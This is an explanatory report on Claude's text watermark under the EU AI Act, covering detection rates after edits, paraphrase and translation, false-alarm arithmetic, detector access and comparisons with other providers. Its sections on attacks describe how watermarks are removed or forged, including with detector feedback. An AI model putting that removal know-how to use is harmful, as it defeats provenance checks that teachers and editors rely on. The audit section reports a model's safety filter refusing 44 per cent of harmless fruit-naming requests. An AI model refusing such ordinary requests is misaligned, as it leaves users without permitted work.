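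The watermark is hardest to detect in code. Anthropic acknowledges that code generally carries less of it, and in the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues, which used short programming exercises, detection stayed close to chance at every length the programs reached. A long program with many comments should give a detector more evidence, but nobody has measured this for Claude. Source code needs no mark, so poor detection is less of a problem for Anthropic's compliance than for programming teachers, who should not expect the detector to settle who wrote a homework exercise.

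### Copying, small changes and mixing

As Anthropic says, copied text keeps the watermark, but an excerpt contains less evidence of it than the full answer. On Gemma, the chance of detection was 59 per cent for 400 tokens and 39 per cent for 200, so quoting half of an answer can make it undetectable. The first four tokens of an excerpt also contribute nothing, because calculating their g-values requires the text before them.

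Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely. The table shows Liang and colleagues' results for SynthID-Text, again with 1 per cent of unmarked texts wrongly flagged.

| Change to the marked text | Marked texts still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Contractions written out | 93.2% |
| Common misspellings | 92.8% |
| Synonyms | 91.9% |
| All capitals made lower case | 85.6% |
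| Words exchanged with one another | 41.5% |
| Typing errors | 32.1% |
| One marked passage, a quarter of a human text | 82.9% |
| Three marked passages, each a tenth of a human text | 59.2% |
| One marked passage, a tenth of a human text | 3.9% |
| Paraphrase by another model, lighter setting | 65.4% |
| Paraphrase by another model, heavier setting | 49.8% |
| Translation into French and back | 23.2% |

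Anthropic's assurance holds for typical copy-editing changes, such as writing out contractions or choosing a synonym. It holds less well for typos, which readers may barely notice but which break a word into different tokens. How light an edit looks is therefore only a rough guide to its effect on the watermark.

Anthropic also warns that the mark may become undetectable when someone mixes Claude's text into other writing. Liang and colleagues' figures support this when the marked share is small. In the formula above, a passage that makes up a tenth of a document contributes only a tenth of the usual excess to the average. But they detected the mark 81.9 per cent of the time when three marked passages together made up three quarters of the text, slightly less often than when one passage made up a quarter. More marked text should have been easier to detect, so small differences in the table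 probably mean little.

A positive result for a mixed document doesn't show which parts came from Claude. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) distinguishes detecting a watermark in a whole text from localisation, which means estimating which tokens still carry the signal. Localisation is harder because those tokens may be few and scattered. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) proposes a way to locate edits, but it relies on a watermark with a special pattern, so it can't be used on text Claude has already produced.

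A teacher could instead check each paragraph separately, but each check would use less text, and running more checks makes a false alarm more likely. If the false-positive rate is 1 per cent per paragraph and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 unmarked paragraphs gets flagged is about 18 per cent.

### Paraphrase by another model

Anthropic accepts that paraphrasing can make the watermark undetectable, and experiments bear this out.

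Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase texts that their detectors had already caught. After one paraphrase, the detection rate was below 30 per cent for every watermark tested. Tamim and Khan used a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and rejected any paraphrase that strayed too far from the original meaning. The SynthID-Text detector missed 58 of 59 paraphrases of texts it had caught. All 59 were versions of the only six texts it had caught, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Still, it agrees with a small test in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), an earlier paper by Nemecek and two co-authors, in which, according to Tamim and Khan, a paraphrase prevented detection in four of five cases.

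Other watermarks share this weakness with Google DeepMind's method. *VOW* (2026) compares several and reports that paraphrasing damaged them far more than replacing synonyms did, leaving none reliably detectable. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that someone who can judge a text's quality and generate rewrites can remove any watermark that preserves quality. This rules out a permanent mark of that kind, but it doesn't show that everyone who rewords a paragraph will succeed in removing it.

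Better detectors may recover some of the loss, and providers could improve them without changing the watermark. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes a detector with an area under the curve of 0.912 after eight successive paraphrases, though the quality of the text had suffered badly by then. But the area under the curve covers all possible thresholds, including some with far too many false positives, so a high value doesn't guarantee good detection at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

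The watermark in a paraphrased text also depends on which model paraphrased it. If another company's model did, the text may carry that company's watermark, which Anthropic's detector can't find. If Claude paraphrases a text that a person wrote, the result carries Claude's watermark.

### Translation by another tool and by Claude

When another tool translates Claude's answer, that tool chooses the new words. Their g-values are unrelated to Claude's choices, so no signal should remain except in names and other words that stay the same. Anthropic lists translation among the reasons a mark may be missing, and Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the watermark doesn't survive it.

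Translating a text back into its original language can restore some of the original wording, which probably explains why Liang and colleagues still detected 23 per cent of their texts after translation into French and back. Detection also depends on the original language. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) examined other watermarks, including Kirchenbauer's green list. After texts were translated, paraphrased and translated again, detection worked fairly well for those originally in English and very poorly for the rest. Results from English experiments may therefore overstate how well detection works in much of the EU.

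Anthropic marks Claude's translations regardless of who wrote the original. Nobody appears to have published a detection rate for such translations. It may be lower than for an open-ended answer of the same length, because the original limits what Claude can write. Detection could also depend on the language. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite later evaluations in which the detectability of watermarks varied across 11 languages.

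An author who translates a novel with Claude therefore has more reason to expect a positive result than one who has Claude write the English text and then uses another translator. This could mislead anyone using the result to find out who came up with the story.

### When Claude corrects someone's text

Anthropic says that a few corrections to grammar and punctuation may leave no detectable watermark, and the arithmetic supports this for short texts. If Claude changes 20 words in a 400-word essay, it has written 5 per cent of the text, and the formula gives a score only 0.24 standard deviations above chance. Even this is an overestimate, because the formula assumes that Claude can choose freely between words for each correction, and a misspelt word usually has only one correct spelling.

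Longer texts are different. To have an even chance of passing a threshold with 1 per cent false positives, a text has to score about 2.3 standard deviations above chance. The necessary share of Claude's choices falls as the text gets longer:

| Scored words in the text | Share that has to be Claude's choices |
|---|---|
| 400 | 49% |
| 4,000 | 15% |
| 40,000 | 5% |

These shares apply only to the one-layer weather example, and the real ones depend on settings that Anthropic has not disclosed. But the pattern should hold for any detector that averages over the whole text. Editing too light to detect in a school essay could be detectable in a thesis or a novel if Claude edited all of it to the same degree. So the novelists who worried about their reputations in August had more reason for concern than Anthropic's example suggests, at least if they let Claude rephrase sentences as well as correct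 commas.

How often this happens is unknown. Nemecek and colleagues note that error rates are normally calculated on the assumption that the text contains no watermark at all, and that few rates have been published for human writing edited by a model. Such text doesn't fit neatly into either category.

### How often a positive result would be wrong

Suppose a school system checks 10,000 essays of 200 tokens each, and Claude wrote 1,000 of them. A detector with the rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured would find 39 per cent of Claude's essays and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 9,000.

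| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |
| Not written by Claude | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 480 | 9,520 | 10,000 |

Of the 480 flagged essays, 90 are false alarms, so nearly one accusation in five would be unjustified. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent therefore does not mean that a flag is 99 per cent certain to be correct.

The probability that Claude wrote a flagged essay depends heavily on how many pupils used Claude. A positive result multiplies the odds that Claude wrote an essay by 0.39/0.01, or 39. If Claude wrote one essay in ten, the odds rise from 1:9 to 39:9. If it wrote one in a hundred, they rise only from 1:99 to 39:99.

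If pupils revise their essays and the detection rate halves, correct flags fall from 390 to 195, while wrong flags stay at 90. The false-positive rate could also be higher than intended. Tamim and Khan's version of SynthID-Text flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts (5.4 per cent) that a model had paraphrased without adding a watermark. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 490 of the 9,000 essays, more than it would flag correctly. Tamim and Khan did not adjust their threshold to reach a chosen error rate, so a careful provider should do better, but a school can't assume this when the provider hasn't published its error rates.

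A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but would miss even more of Claude's essays. Longer texts would help more. If the essays were 400 tokens long, the same detector would flag between 560 and 590 of Claude's and still only 90 of the others.

### What a result means for a teacher or an editor

A convincing positive result is evidence that Claude chose much of the wording but, as Anthropic says, doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A positive result may also come from Claude's translation of a student's own essay, or from a long passage that the writer openly quoted from Claude. A course that bans all AI use would have to treat the same result differently from one that allows help with language.

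A flag gives a teacher grounds to ask the pupil questions, and the answers are likely to be more informative than the score. A pupil who wrote the essay can usually explain the argument and may have earlier drafts. An editor can likewise ask a contributor how they produced the piece before deciding whether it breaches the publication's policy.

The number of texts checked also matters. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a teacher who checks 300 essays a year should expect about three false alarms, even if nobody in the class uses Claude. Delbianco and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance how to allow for repeated checks. Two flags on different essays by one pupil are much stronger evidence than one, provided the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because phrases that a pupil uses in both essays get the same g-values in each.

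People who write in a second language may rely more on Claude to translate or rephrase their work, so their text may test positive for the watermark more often. Those results would be technically correct but easy to misread. Style detectors have also flagged non-native writers more often, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. Nemecek and colleagues note that this finding doesn't carry over directly to a watermark, which depends on the key and not on style.

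A score would need more support in court than in a staff room. Tamim and Khan compared watermark evidence with the five *Daubert* criteria, which American federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. None of the three watermarks they tested met more than two criteria, mainly because of the requirement for a known error rate. Their experiment was small and did not include Claude, but the same obstacle applies to Claude while Anthropic keeps its error rates private. They also note that American courts accepted bite-mark comparison and other forensic methods for decades before anyone had properly validated them, and that wrongful convictions followed.

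A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. In the school example, 610 of Claude's 1,000 essays were not flagged, so a negative result only lowers the chance that Claude wrote a given essay from 10 per cent to 6.4 per cent. That doesn't prove a pupil's innocence, and it gives a teacher who already had good grounds for suspicion little reason to change their mind.

A negative result on a long, unedited text is better evidence that no marked Claude model wrote it. The text could still have come from an older, unmarked Claude model or another company's model, so a magazine that promises its readers human writing can't base that promise on Anthropic's detector.

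## Who can run the detector, and what outsiders have found without it

Most readers cannot check a text for Claude's watermark, because only Anthropic has the key and only organisations it approves can use its detector. In its August explanation, Anthropic promised a detection API "soon". According to Desyatirikov, the company updated the explanation on 1 September, the day it launched the first marked models, to say that the API was in private preview. The API was still in private preview three months later.

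### Who can apply

Under the latest known terms, dated 3 December 2026, Anthropic offers the text detector to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. It also offers access to selected companies that must check marks on their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Applicants register their interest through the Claude Watermark Detector Access Request Form, which is linked from the help-centre article. Anthropic plans to widen access over time but gives no date and does not explain how it decides on applications.

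The list closely matches the experts the Code requires providers to admit. It leaves out novelists, students and freelance translators, although their work is the most likely to be checked. A university can apply for access, but a student it accuses cannot run earlier drafts through the detector or find out whether a small change reverses the result.

Researchers may not be able to use the detector either. Desyatirikov, who works at ITMO University in St Petersburg, was not eligible and has asked for access. The paper does not explain why Desyatirikov was ineligible, but location may be one reason, since the Code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires providers to make detection available "in the Union".

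The Code lets a provider offer its detector by publishing a specification, releasing software or running an online service. For SynthID-Text as published, an online service is almost the only option, because anyone who ran the detector on their own computer would need the secret key. An online service keeps the key with Anthropic, but everyone then depends on the company to keep the service running. To address this, the Code allows signatories to retire a detector only if they replace it with one that works at least as well and still detects older marks. A company that closes down without a replacement will hand its detector to the authorities.

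Anthropic does not say publicly whether the API returns a score, a probability or a yes-or-no answer. In any form, a match means that Claude may have written or processed the text, and the absence of a match does not rule this out. Anthropic has published no error rates, although the Code requires signatories to measure and report them for texts of different lengths and kinds. Unless the company shares its figures privately with approved users, a newspaper that gets a match can't judge how much weight to give it.

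### The free file checker

Anyone can check a file by selecting it on Anthropic's web page. The tool looks for a Content Credential from Claude without sending the file anywhere. A match doesn't show who created the content, and no match means little because files lose their credentials easily.

Anthropic adds that the checker "only reads the attached credential, not the file itself". Taken literally, this would mean that the checker doesn't compare the credential with the image, so it could miss changes made after Claude signed the file. A full C2PA check includes that comparison, so for anyone who needs to rely on an image, it is safer to run it through another C2PA tool as well.

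Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* compared the tools available from other companies in August and found none that let the public check text. OpenAI's covered images and audio, and Google's covered images, video and audio. Google also runs a more comprehensive portal for the same three media. Its *SynthID Detector onboarding form* restricts this portal to active journalists and verification professionals, who must apply from a work email address.

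Search Engine Journal also wondered whether search engines might treat marked pages differently, since Google and Microsoft signed the same Code, but signing does not give them Anthropic's key. Gruber points out that Google's detector can't find Claude's watermark and Anthropic's can't find Gemini's. The Code requires the companies to connect their detectors by February 2027. Until they do, a magazine that wants to check a submission has to ask each provider separately.

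### A company that judges its own mark

Nemecek and colleagues object that Anthropic would rule on disputes about its own watermark. This objection holds even if the company is honest. If someone blames Claude for a defamatory article, Anthropic has an interest in a negative result, and the other side can't have its own expert repeat the test.

A public detector would still use Anthropic's key and threshold, but outsiders could submit thousands of texts of known origin and measure the error rates themselves. Writers could also check their work before a client does.

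The Code calls for caution because results for free-form text can mislead, a problem that doesn't depend on attackers. Members of the public would probably check a lot of short messages. Search Engine Journal predicts that some people will treat a match as proof, and that clients, universities and marketplaces will demand evidence of human authorship before anyone can provide it. A public detector could make such demands more common, though publishing the error rates and withholding results for very short texts would reduce the harm.

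Security is the other main reason for secrecy. Researchers had long assumed that access to a detector would make it much easier to remove or forge a watermark, but until October nobody had systematically measured how much easier.

### What an attacker gains from a detector

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers who had a detector with attackers who did not. The researchers work at Meta and the University of Maryland. Meta has signed the Code, so it also has to decide who can run its detector. The researchers used the open model Qwen2.5-7B to answer 1,000 questions, with answers averaging about 360 tokens. For forgery, they started from human answers of about 220 tokens. They set the detector to flag one in 1,000 unmarked texts.

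The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the watermark had a single key. Removal means the detector no longer flags a marked text, and forgery means it flags one written by a human.

| Watermark and attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Detector showing every token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's method, removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Aaronson's method, removal by changing a tenth of the text | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
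| Aaronson's method, forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Aaronson's method, forgery by changing a tenth of the text | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Green list, removal by rephrasing | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Green list, forgery by rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |

A detector that shows every token's score is clearly too dangerous to release, because an attacker can see which words to change. Showing only a p-value for the whole text, which is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, is hardly safer. The attacker can remove a word and work out its score from the change in the p-value.

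A yes-or-no answer helps an attacker much less. Someone who wants to remove the watermark can try increasingly loose paraphrases and stop at the first one the detector doesn't flag, which raises the success rate somewhat and damages the text less. Forgery attempts still succeed at a rate close to chance, but a forger can keep submitting texts until one is wrongly flagged. If the detector wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,000, a person who submits 1,000 independent unmarked texts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Limits on the number of queries would make this harder.

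Secrecy offers little protection against removal, since plain rephrasing without a detector succeeded in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. Search Engine Journal describes another paraphrasing attack, presented in 2025, that defeated seven recent watermarks almost every time for $0.88 per million tokens, without access to the model or the watermarking algorithm. Milis and colleagues consider the character cleaning in Guillaume Meyer's removal tool on GitHub unnecessary, and the rest of the tool equivalent to their own rephrasing attack.

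The results give Anthropic a good reason to hide the detector's scores, but a weaker reason to refuse the public a limited number of yes-or-no checks. A yes-or-no answer is safer against attackers than a score, but less useful to an accused writer, who needs to know how narrowly the text crossed the threshold.

### A watermark with a public half

Milis and colleagues propose a watermark with two keys, one public and one private. For each token, the software picks one key at random and uses it for the watermark. Anyone can test for the public key, while the provider's detector combines the scores for both keys.

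The private key also lets the provider detect tampering. In an untouched text, neither key should have a systematically higher score, so the difference

T = public score − private score

should be close to zero. Someone who uses the public detector to guide their edits changes mainly the public score. Forgery therefore tends to make T positive, and removal tends to make it negative. To judge whether T is suspiciously large, the provider randomly reverses the sign of each token's contribution many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference of that size.

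The test works well against careless attackers, who push the public score as far as they can, but less well against those who stop shortly after fooling the public detector. Careful forgers with full access to the public key's scores, who changed about a fifth of a human text, fooled the public detector almost every time, and 44.7 per cent of their texts also passed both of the provider's private checks. Careful removal by rephrasing succeeded 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent without a detector, with almost the same loss of quality. Milis and colleagues call the remaining risk "real but bounded", which is fair for removal but understates the risk of forgery, since forgery almost never succeeded without a detector.

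Splitting the key also weakens the watermark. In the weather example, a text with 400 choices scores 4.8 standard deviations above chance under a single key. If each key governed half the choices, the score would be only 2.4 on the public detector and about 3.4 on the provider's combined detector. The public would need four times as much text to reach the original score, and the provider twice as much. This is consistent with the experiments, in which rephrasing without a detector removed Aaronson's watermark 82 per cent of the time with two keys and 70.4 per cent with one.

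The proposal therefore eases the worry about attackers but makes short texts even harder to judge, and that difficulty is the Code's reason for allowing restricted access. Milis and colleagues got broadly similar results with a version of SynthID-Text, so Anthropic could probably adapt the idea. But Anthropic would have to build both keys into Claude's sampling, and this would not help with text that Claude had already written.

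Forgers can also work without a detector by collecting a large amount of marked text and learning which tokens the key favours. In the same study, this worked on most human texts when the watermark's context was two tokens long, but on at most 3 per cent when it was three. How well it would work against Claude's watermark therefore depends partly on its context length, which is undisclosed.

### Looking for the watermark from outside

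Desyatirikov investigated whether someone without the key can tell that Claude has a watermark. The audit began with a test that Gloaguen and colleagues published in 2025. The test relies on the same key and the same few preceding tokens always favouring the same next words.

In the test, the model completes a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. There are ten openings, including "I ate", "I chose" and "I picked", and nine numbers, each made of one repeated digit. If the watermark depends on preceding text only as far back as the number, the model should favour the same fruit after 3333 whichever opening comes before it. Without a watermark, its preferences should not match across openings this consistently. The maximum score is 10, when the preferences shift in the same way for all ten openings.

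A small open model scored 10 on the test with SynthID-Text and 1 without it. The test found no sign of a watermark on Claude. Desyatirikov tried ten versions of it on Fable 5.1 between 6 and 13 September, varying the numbers, the words and how the request was sent. One version was uninformative because the model nearly always picked pears, and none of the others scored above 2.

Fable could have had a watermark despite the failure. If repeated-context masking covers the user's prompt, which a one-line change to the public code would allow, Claude chooses the fruit without the watermark because it copies the number from the prompt. When Desyatirikov made that change on the open model, the score fell to 1, although the watermark was still active elsewhere in the text.

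Two attempts to avoid the problem failed. One described the number instead of showing it, as "twelve copies of the digit 3", but naming a digit was enough to change which fruit an unmarked open model preferred. The other asked for two lines with the same or different numbers and compared the second fruit. It worked on the open model, but on Claude it gave a positive result even for Haiku 4.5, which had no watermark at the time. The wording of the request had already influenced the first fruit. Fable chose bananas 42 per cent of the time when asked for the same number twice and 13 per cent when asked for different numbers. Neither Claude model ever repeated a fruit on the second line.

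### The test with forty digits

The final version showed Claude a forty-digit number with a space after every digit and asked for the number without spaces, followed by the word "plums", "limes", "dates" or "kiwis". The unspaced number was not in the prompt, so Claude had to assemble it. The nine numbers differed only in the last digit.

Fable's choices now depended strongly on that digit. It chose kiwis 68 per cent of the time after a final 1 and 72 per cent after a 2, but only 20 per cent after a 3 and 19 per cent after a 5. To compare models, Desyatirikov calculated the average share of each model's most frequent word for each number, adjusting for differences between eight of the openings. The gap between the highest and lowest shares was 0.57 for Fable, 0.07 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.12 for Sonnet 5, which was also unmarked then.

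Under the rules Desyatirikov had set before collecting the data, the result was inconclusive. Fable's safety filter had refused 44 per cent of the requests, mostly for the openings "I gathered" and "I harvested". The number of refusals also varied with the final digit, from 78 to 177 in the first round, so the filter could have produced part of the pattern by removing some answers more often than others. Later checks made this less likely, since the shift was just as large where refusals were rare, but they could not replace the planned verdict. The main test's p-value also depended on the method used to estimate random variation. It was at most 0.0005 with the planned method and 0.055 with an alternative.

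Desyatirikov ran the same test on Qwen3-8B, an open model without a watermark, and found a shift of 0.59, slightly larger than Fable's. A model can evidently produce certain fruits more often after certain digits without being watermarked, so the size of Fable's shift alone is not evidence of a watermark.

Putting the number in the prompt without spaces reduced the shift to 0.10 for both Fable and the unmarked Qwen model. Anthropic's masking would explain Fable's drop if it covers the prompt, but it would not explain Qwen's, so the comparison does not show how Claude handles text from a prompt.

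### What changed when Anthropic marked Sonnet 5

The best evidence came when Desyatirikov repeated the test on 8 November, after Anthropic had begun to watermark Sonnet 5. The repeat used the same prompts as in September and added two models that had carried the watermark from launch. The last column shows how closely each model's preferences across the nine numbers matched Fable's, where 1 is a perfect match.

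| Model and date | Marked? | Shift | Correlation with Fable's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | Yes | 0.57 | |
| Sonnet 5, September | No | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5, November | Yes | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5, September | No | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5, November | Yes, according to Desyatirikov | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5, November | Yes | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5, November | Yes | 0.39 | 0.89 |

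With only nine numbers to compare, a correlation of about 0.5 can easily arise by chance, but one of 0.86 is much less likely to. Claude refused no requests in November, so the safety filter can't have produced the new pattern. A built-in bias toward certain digits doesn't explain it either, unless Anthropic changed something else about Sonnet 5 between the two tests. Sonnet 5's result was again formally inconclusive, because the main test gave a p-value of 0.016 and the plan required one below 0.01. Sonnet 5.5 passed that test, though Desyatirikov had included it only as an exploratory case.

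Haiku 4.5 is the exception. Desyatirikov read Anthropic's list on 8 November to mean that the model was marked, and does not explain why the test found no signal in it. But on 13 November the list apparently still gave Haiku 4.5 only file credentials. If so, the model had no text watermark when Desyatirikov tested it, and the negative result supports the watermark explanation. If it was marked, the test can miss a working watermark on Claude. That would not be surprising, since on the open model the original test detected a deliberately weak watermark only 13 per cent of the time, even with 1,000 answers per prompt.

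Together, the results make it likely that the test picked up Claude's watermark and that several models share keys. If so, the match between Fable in September and Sonnet 5 in November means that Anthropic kept at least some keys for about two months. Using the same keys for that long would do little to keep repeated answers varied. The results don't measure how well the official detector works or how often it wrongly flags human writing.

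Even the official detector could find almost no evidence in a single answer from the audit, because each answer contains only one free choice, the fruit. Desyatirikov could instead submit long texts from the same models to confirm that Anthropic marks their output, but acknowledges that this would not prove that the watermark caused the shift. With its key, Anthropic could go further and calculate which of the four words the watermark favours after each of the nine numbers, then compare the result with Desyatirikov's data.

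## Whether Claude had to be marked worldwide and for every use

Desyatirikov, who works in Russia, apparently found the watermark that Anthropic adds to Claude's answers because of an EU law. A user in Texas who asks Claude to correct the commas in a private email gets the same watermark, although the user is outside the EU and the law exempts such corrections. Anthropic could in principle have limited the watermark by place, by task or both, but each limit has different obstacles.

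### Anthropic's reason for marking everywhere

The one reason Anthropic gives for marking output worldwide is that it does not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". In August it promised to keep evaluating other approaches and share updates. On 3 December, Anthropic still stated on its help page that marking applies "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide".

Anthropic does not say that the AI Act requires worldwide marking, or that regional marking is impossible. The word "durable" suggests that the company could have built a regional switch but did not trust it to keep working.

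Raschka had asked why Anthropic didn't mark text for EU users only, and he later added an answer someone had given him. Anthropic offers Claude in the EU, so the marking duty applies to the company, and it can't know when Claude generates a text where that text will end up. On this view, the only reliable way to comply is to mark everything.

Article 2 of the AI Act gives this argument some support. The Act covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, and also providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. If a consultant in New York has Claude write a report for a client in Madrid, the request comes from the US but the report is used in the EU. A provider that marked only responses to requests from the EU would leave that report unmarked.

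Under this argument, though, almost every AI company in the world would have to mark almost everything, since nearly any text could eventually reach a European reader. Recital 22 of the Act refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". That covers the report for Madrid, but probably not a Texan's private email that somebody later forwards to Paris. The Act therefore probably doesn't require worldwide marking, although it is the safest way to comply.

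### What a regional switch would take

Switching the watermark on or off for one request should not be difficult. The software adds it during sampling, and some older Claude models already let developers change a sampling setting, temperature, for each request. Anthropic can evidently treat platforms differently too, since in November it started marking three models on its own services shortly before it did so on Amazon's Bedrock.

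Limiting marking to the EU is difficult because Anthropic cannot always tell which requests come from there. In the Claude app, it could check the internet address, the billing country or both. This would give the right result for most people but the wrong one for some travellers and for anyone using a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country. If the check were right 99 per cent of the time, 10,000 of every million answers to people in the EU would still be unmarked. Article 50(2) requires marking only as far as is technically feasible, so a regulator might accept that error rate, but Anthropic cannot be sure of this.

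The users of developers' programs are harder to locate. If a Canadian company sells a letter-writing tool built on Claude and runs it on a server in Montreal, Anthropic receives requests from Montreal whether the customer is in Toronto or Munich. Cloud partners add to the problem, because a customer may rent computing power in a different region from the one where its readers live.

Providers can attach a regional rule to a customer's project. OpenAI lets eligible API customers choose Europe as the location for a new project, and processes that project's requests there. Customers can't convert an existing project, so they have some work to do to use this option. The setting determines only where OpenAI processes a text, which may have little to do with where people read it.

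A regional switch would also make the watermark easier to avoid. A pupil in Lyon could get an unmarked essay by using a VPN, whereas paraphrasing a marked one takes an extra step and may make it worse. A negative result from the detector would also be weaker evidence that Claude didn't write a text, because the text might come from Claude outside the EU. This is a better argument for worldwide marking than the one Anthropic gives, at least for people who want the watermark to work.

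### OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in the EU only

On 5 October, OpenAI announced that it planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex over the following weeks, for users on all plans but "in the EU only". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Manton Reece, a software developer and blogger, immediately contrasted the plan with Anthropic's global rollout. Reece (2026) thought the whole idea misguided and hoped OpenAI would not expand its watermark.

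OpenAI says it set the regional limit to give itself "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, adds that API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for selected models, but it is off by default. OpenAI was also working with cloud partners to offer the watermark through their services.

The API option avoids the Montreal problem by leaving the decision to the customer. The Canadian company knows or can find out which of its users are in Munich, and could turn the watermark on for them alone. But a customer who has never heard of Article 50 will keep sending unmarked text to people in the EU. With Claude, the same customer gets marked text without doing anything, but can't exclude its users in Toronto.

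It is less clear whether an optional watermark is enough for OpenAI's own compliance. Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, and a company that sells a chatbot under its own name can be the provider of that system even if it uses another company's model. OpenAI could therefore argue that its API customers have the duty to mark output and that it has given them the means to do so. That argument is weaker for a customer that uses the API only for internal writing, because that customer isn't selling a system to anyone.

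OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain, and said it performed at least as well as the alternatives the company tested, including SynthID for text. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figures for this comparison. With a target of 1 per cent false positives, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages about psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, and changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17 per cent. Anthropic has published no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell which company's watermark is easier to detect.

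OpenAI had more time than Anthropic. ChatGPT was on the market before August, so OpenAI had grounds to use the transition period until 2 December. Anthropic had promised to mark every new model from launch, and it released one on 1 September. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, that it was still working to extend its marks to text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". In September, its customer guidance page, *EU AI Act*, still listed watermarks only for images and audio.

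OpenAI's plan is good evidence that a large provider considers regional marking workable and lawful, but it does not yet show that regional marking works well. In an article updated on 6 November, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual ChatGPT users.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral

A year before OpenAI's watermark was due, Google was the only one of the three largest American developers to mark text. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared companies' practices in November 2025. It listed SynthID for Google and found no text watermark in use at OpenAI or Anthropic.

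Google chose to watermark Gemini's text before any EU deadline. InfoQ (2026) describes the watermark, SynthID, as part of the infrastructure that runs Gemini, but it is unclear whether Google treats EU users differently or marks all the text that businesses generate through its API.

InfoQ describes signed metadata and watermarks for images in Meta's consumer products, but doesn't mention a text watermark. Meta's researchers study text watermarks, including the two-key design that would allow a public detector. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral signed the section of the Code that covers marking. Signing commits them to watermarking long passages of plain text, but it doesn't show whether they have started or where they will apply the marks.

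| Company and product | Text watermark in late 2026 | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude, including through cloud partners | On nearly all available models | Worldwide, with no opt-out |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT and Codex | Rollout announced on 5 October for eligible text | EU only |
| OpenAI: API | Optional on selected models | Worldwide, off by default |
| Google: Gemini | In use since 2024 | Regional differences unclear |
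| Meta | Signed the Code; current text marking unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft and Mistral, own models | Signed the Code; current text marking unclear | Unclear |

### California's law does not cover text

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50, so it might seem like a second reason to mark Claude's text, at least in the United States. Edwards raised this possibility in her August post for CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, calling the Californian law "very similar" to the EU's.

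Unlike the EU AI Act, California's law doesn't cover text. Barnes & Thornburg explain that it covers AI-generated images, video and audio, and conclude that it isn't the reason for Claude's text watermark. Aaronson reads the law the same way.

The Californian law could still matter for pictures that Claude produces. It applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users, wherever those users live. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Anthropic cites only EU law as its reason for marking, but a company that has to label images in both California and Europe has less to gain from limiting file credentials to certain regions.

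### The proofread email and the reviewed article

In *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, published in The Next Web on 13 August, Stan (2026) sets out the complaint about marking every use. Stan points out that Anthropic marks text that Claude has only proofread, although standard editing is exempt from marking. Meanwhile, a publisher can print a properly reviewed article written entirely by AI without a visible label. Stan quotes the news site Ars Technica, which called Anthropic's approach "nuke it from orbit".

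The headline exaggerates the contrast between the proofread email and the article by comparing an invisible mark with a visible label. Both texts get a watermark and neither gets a visible label, but the article is much more likely to trigger a detector.

The remaining, narrower complaint is that Anthropic marks exempt edits at all. This complaint is valid, especially for long manuscripts, where such edits may add up to a detectable mark.

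The provider's duty in Article 50(2) applies whether or not text is published, so an email that Claude drafts for someone in the EU generally needs a mark even if only one person will read it. Users may object to marking private text, but the requirement comes from the law rather than from excess caution at Anthropic.

Stan gives the usual defence of marking everything, that a model-level watermark can't distinguish a full draft from a corrected comma. A related defence is that the provider can't know what people will later do with a text, which is clearly right about the reviewed article.

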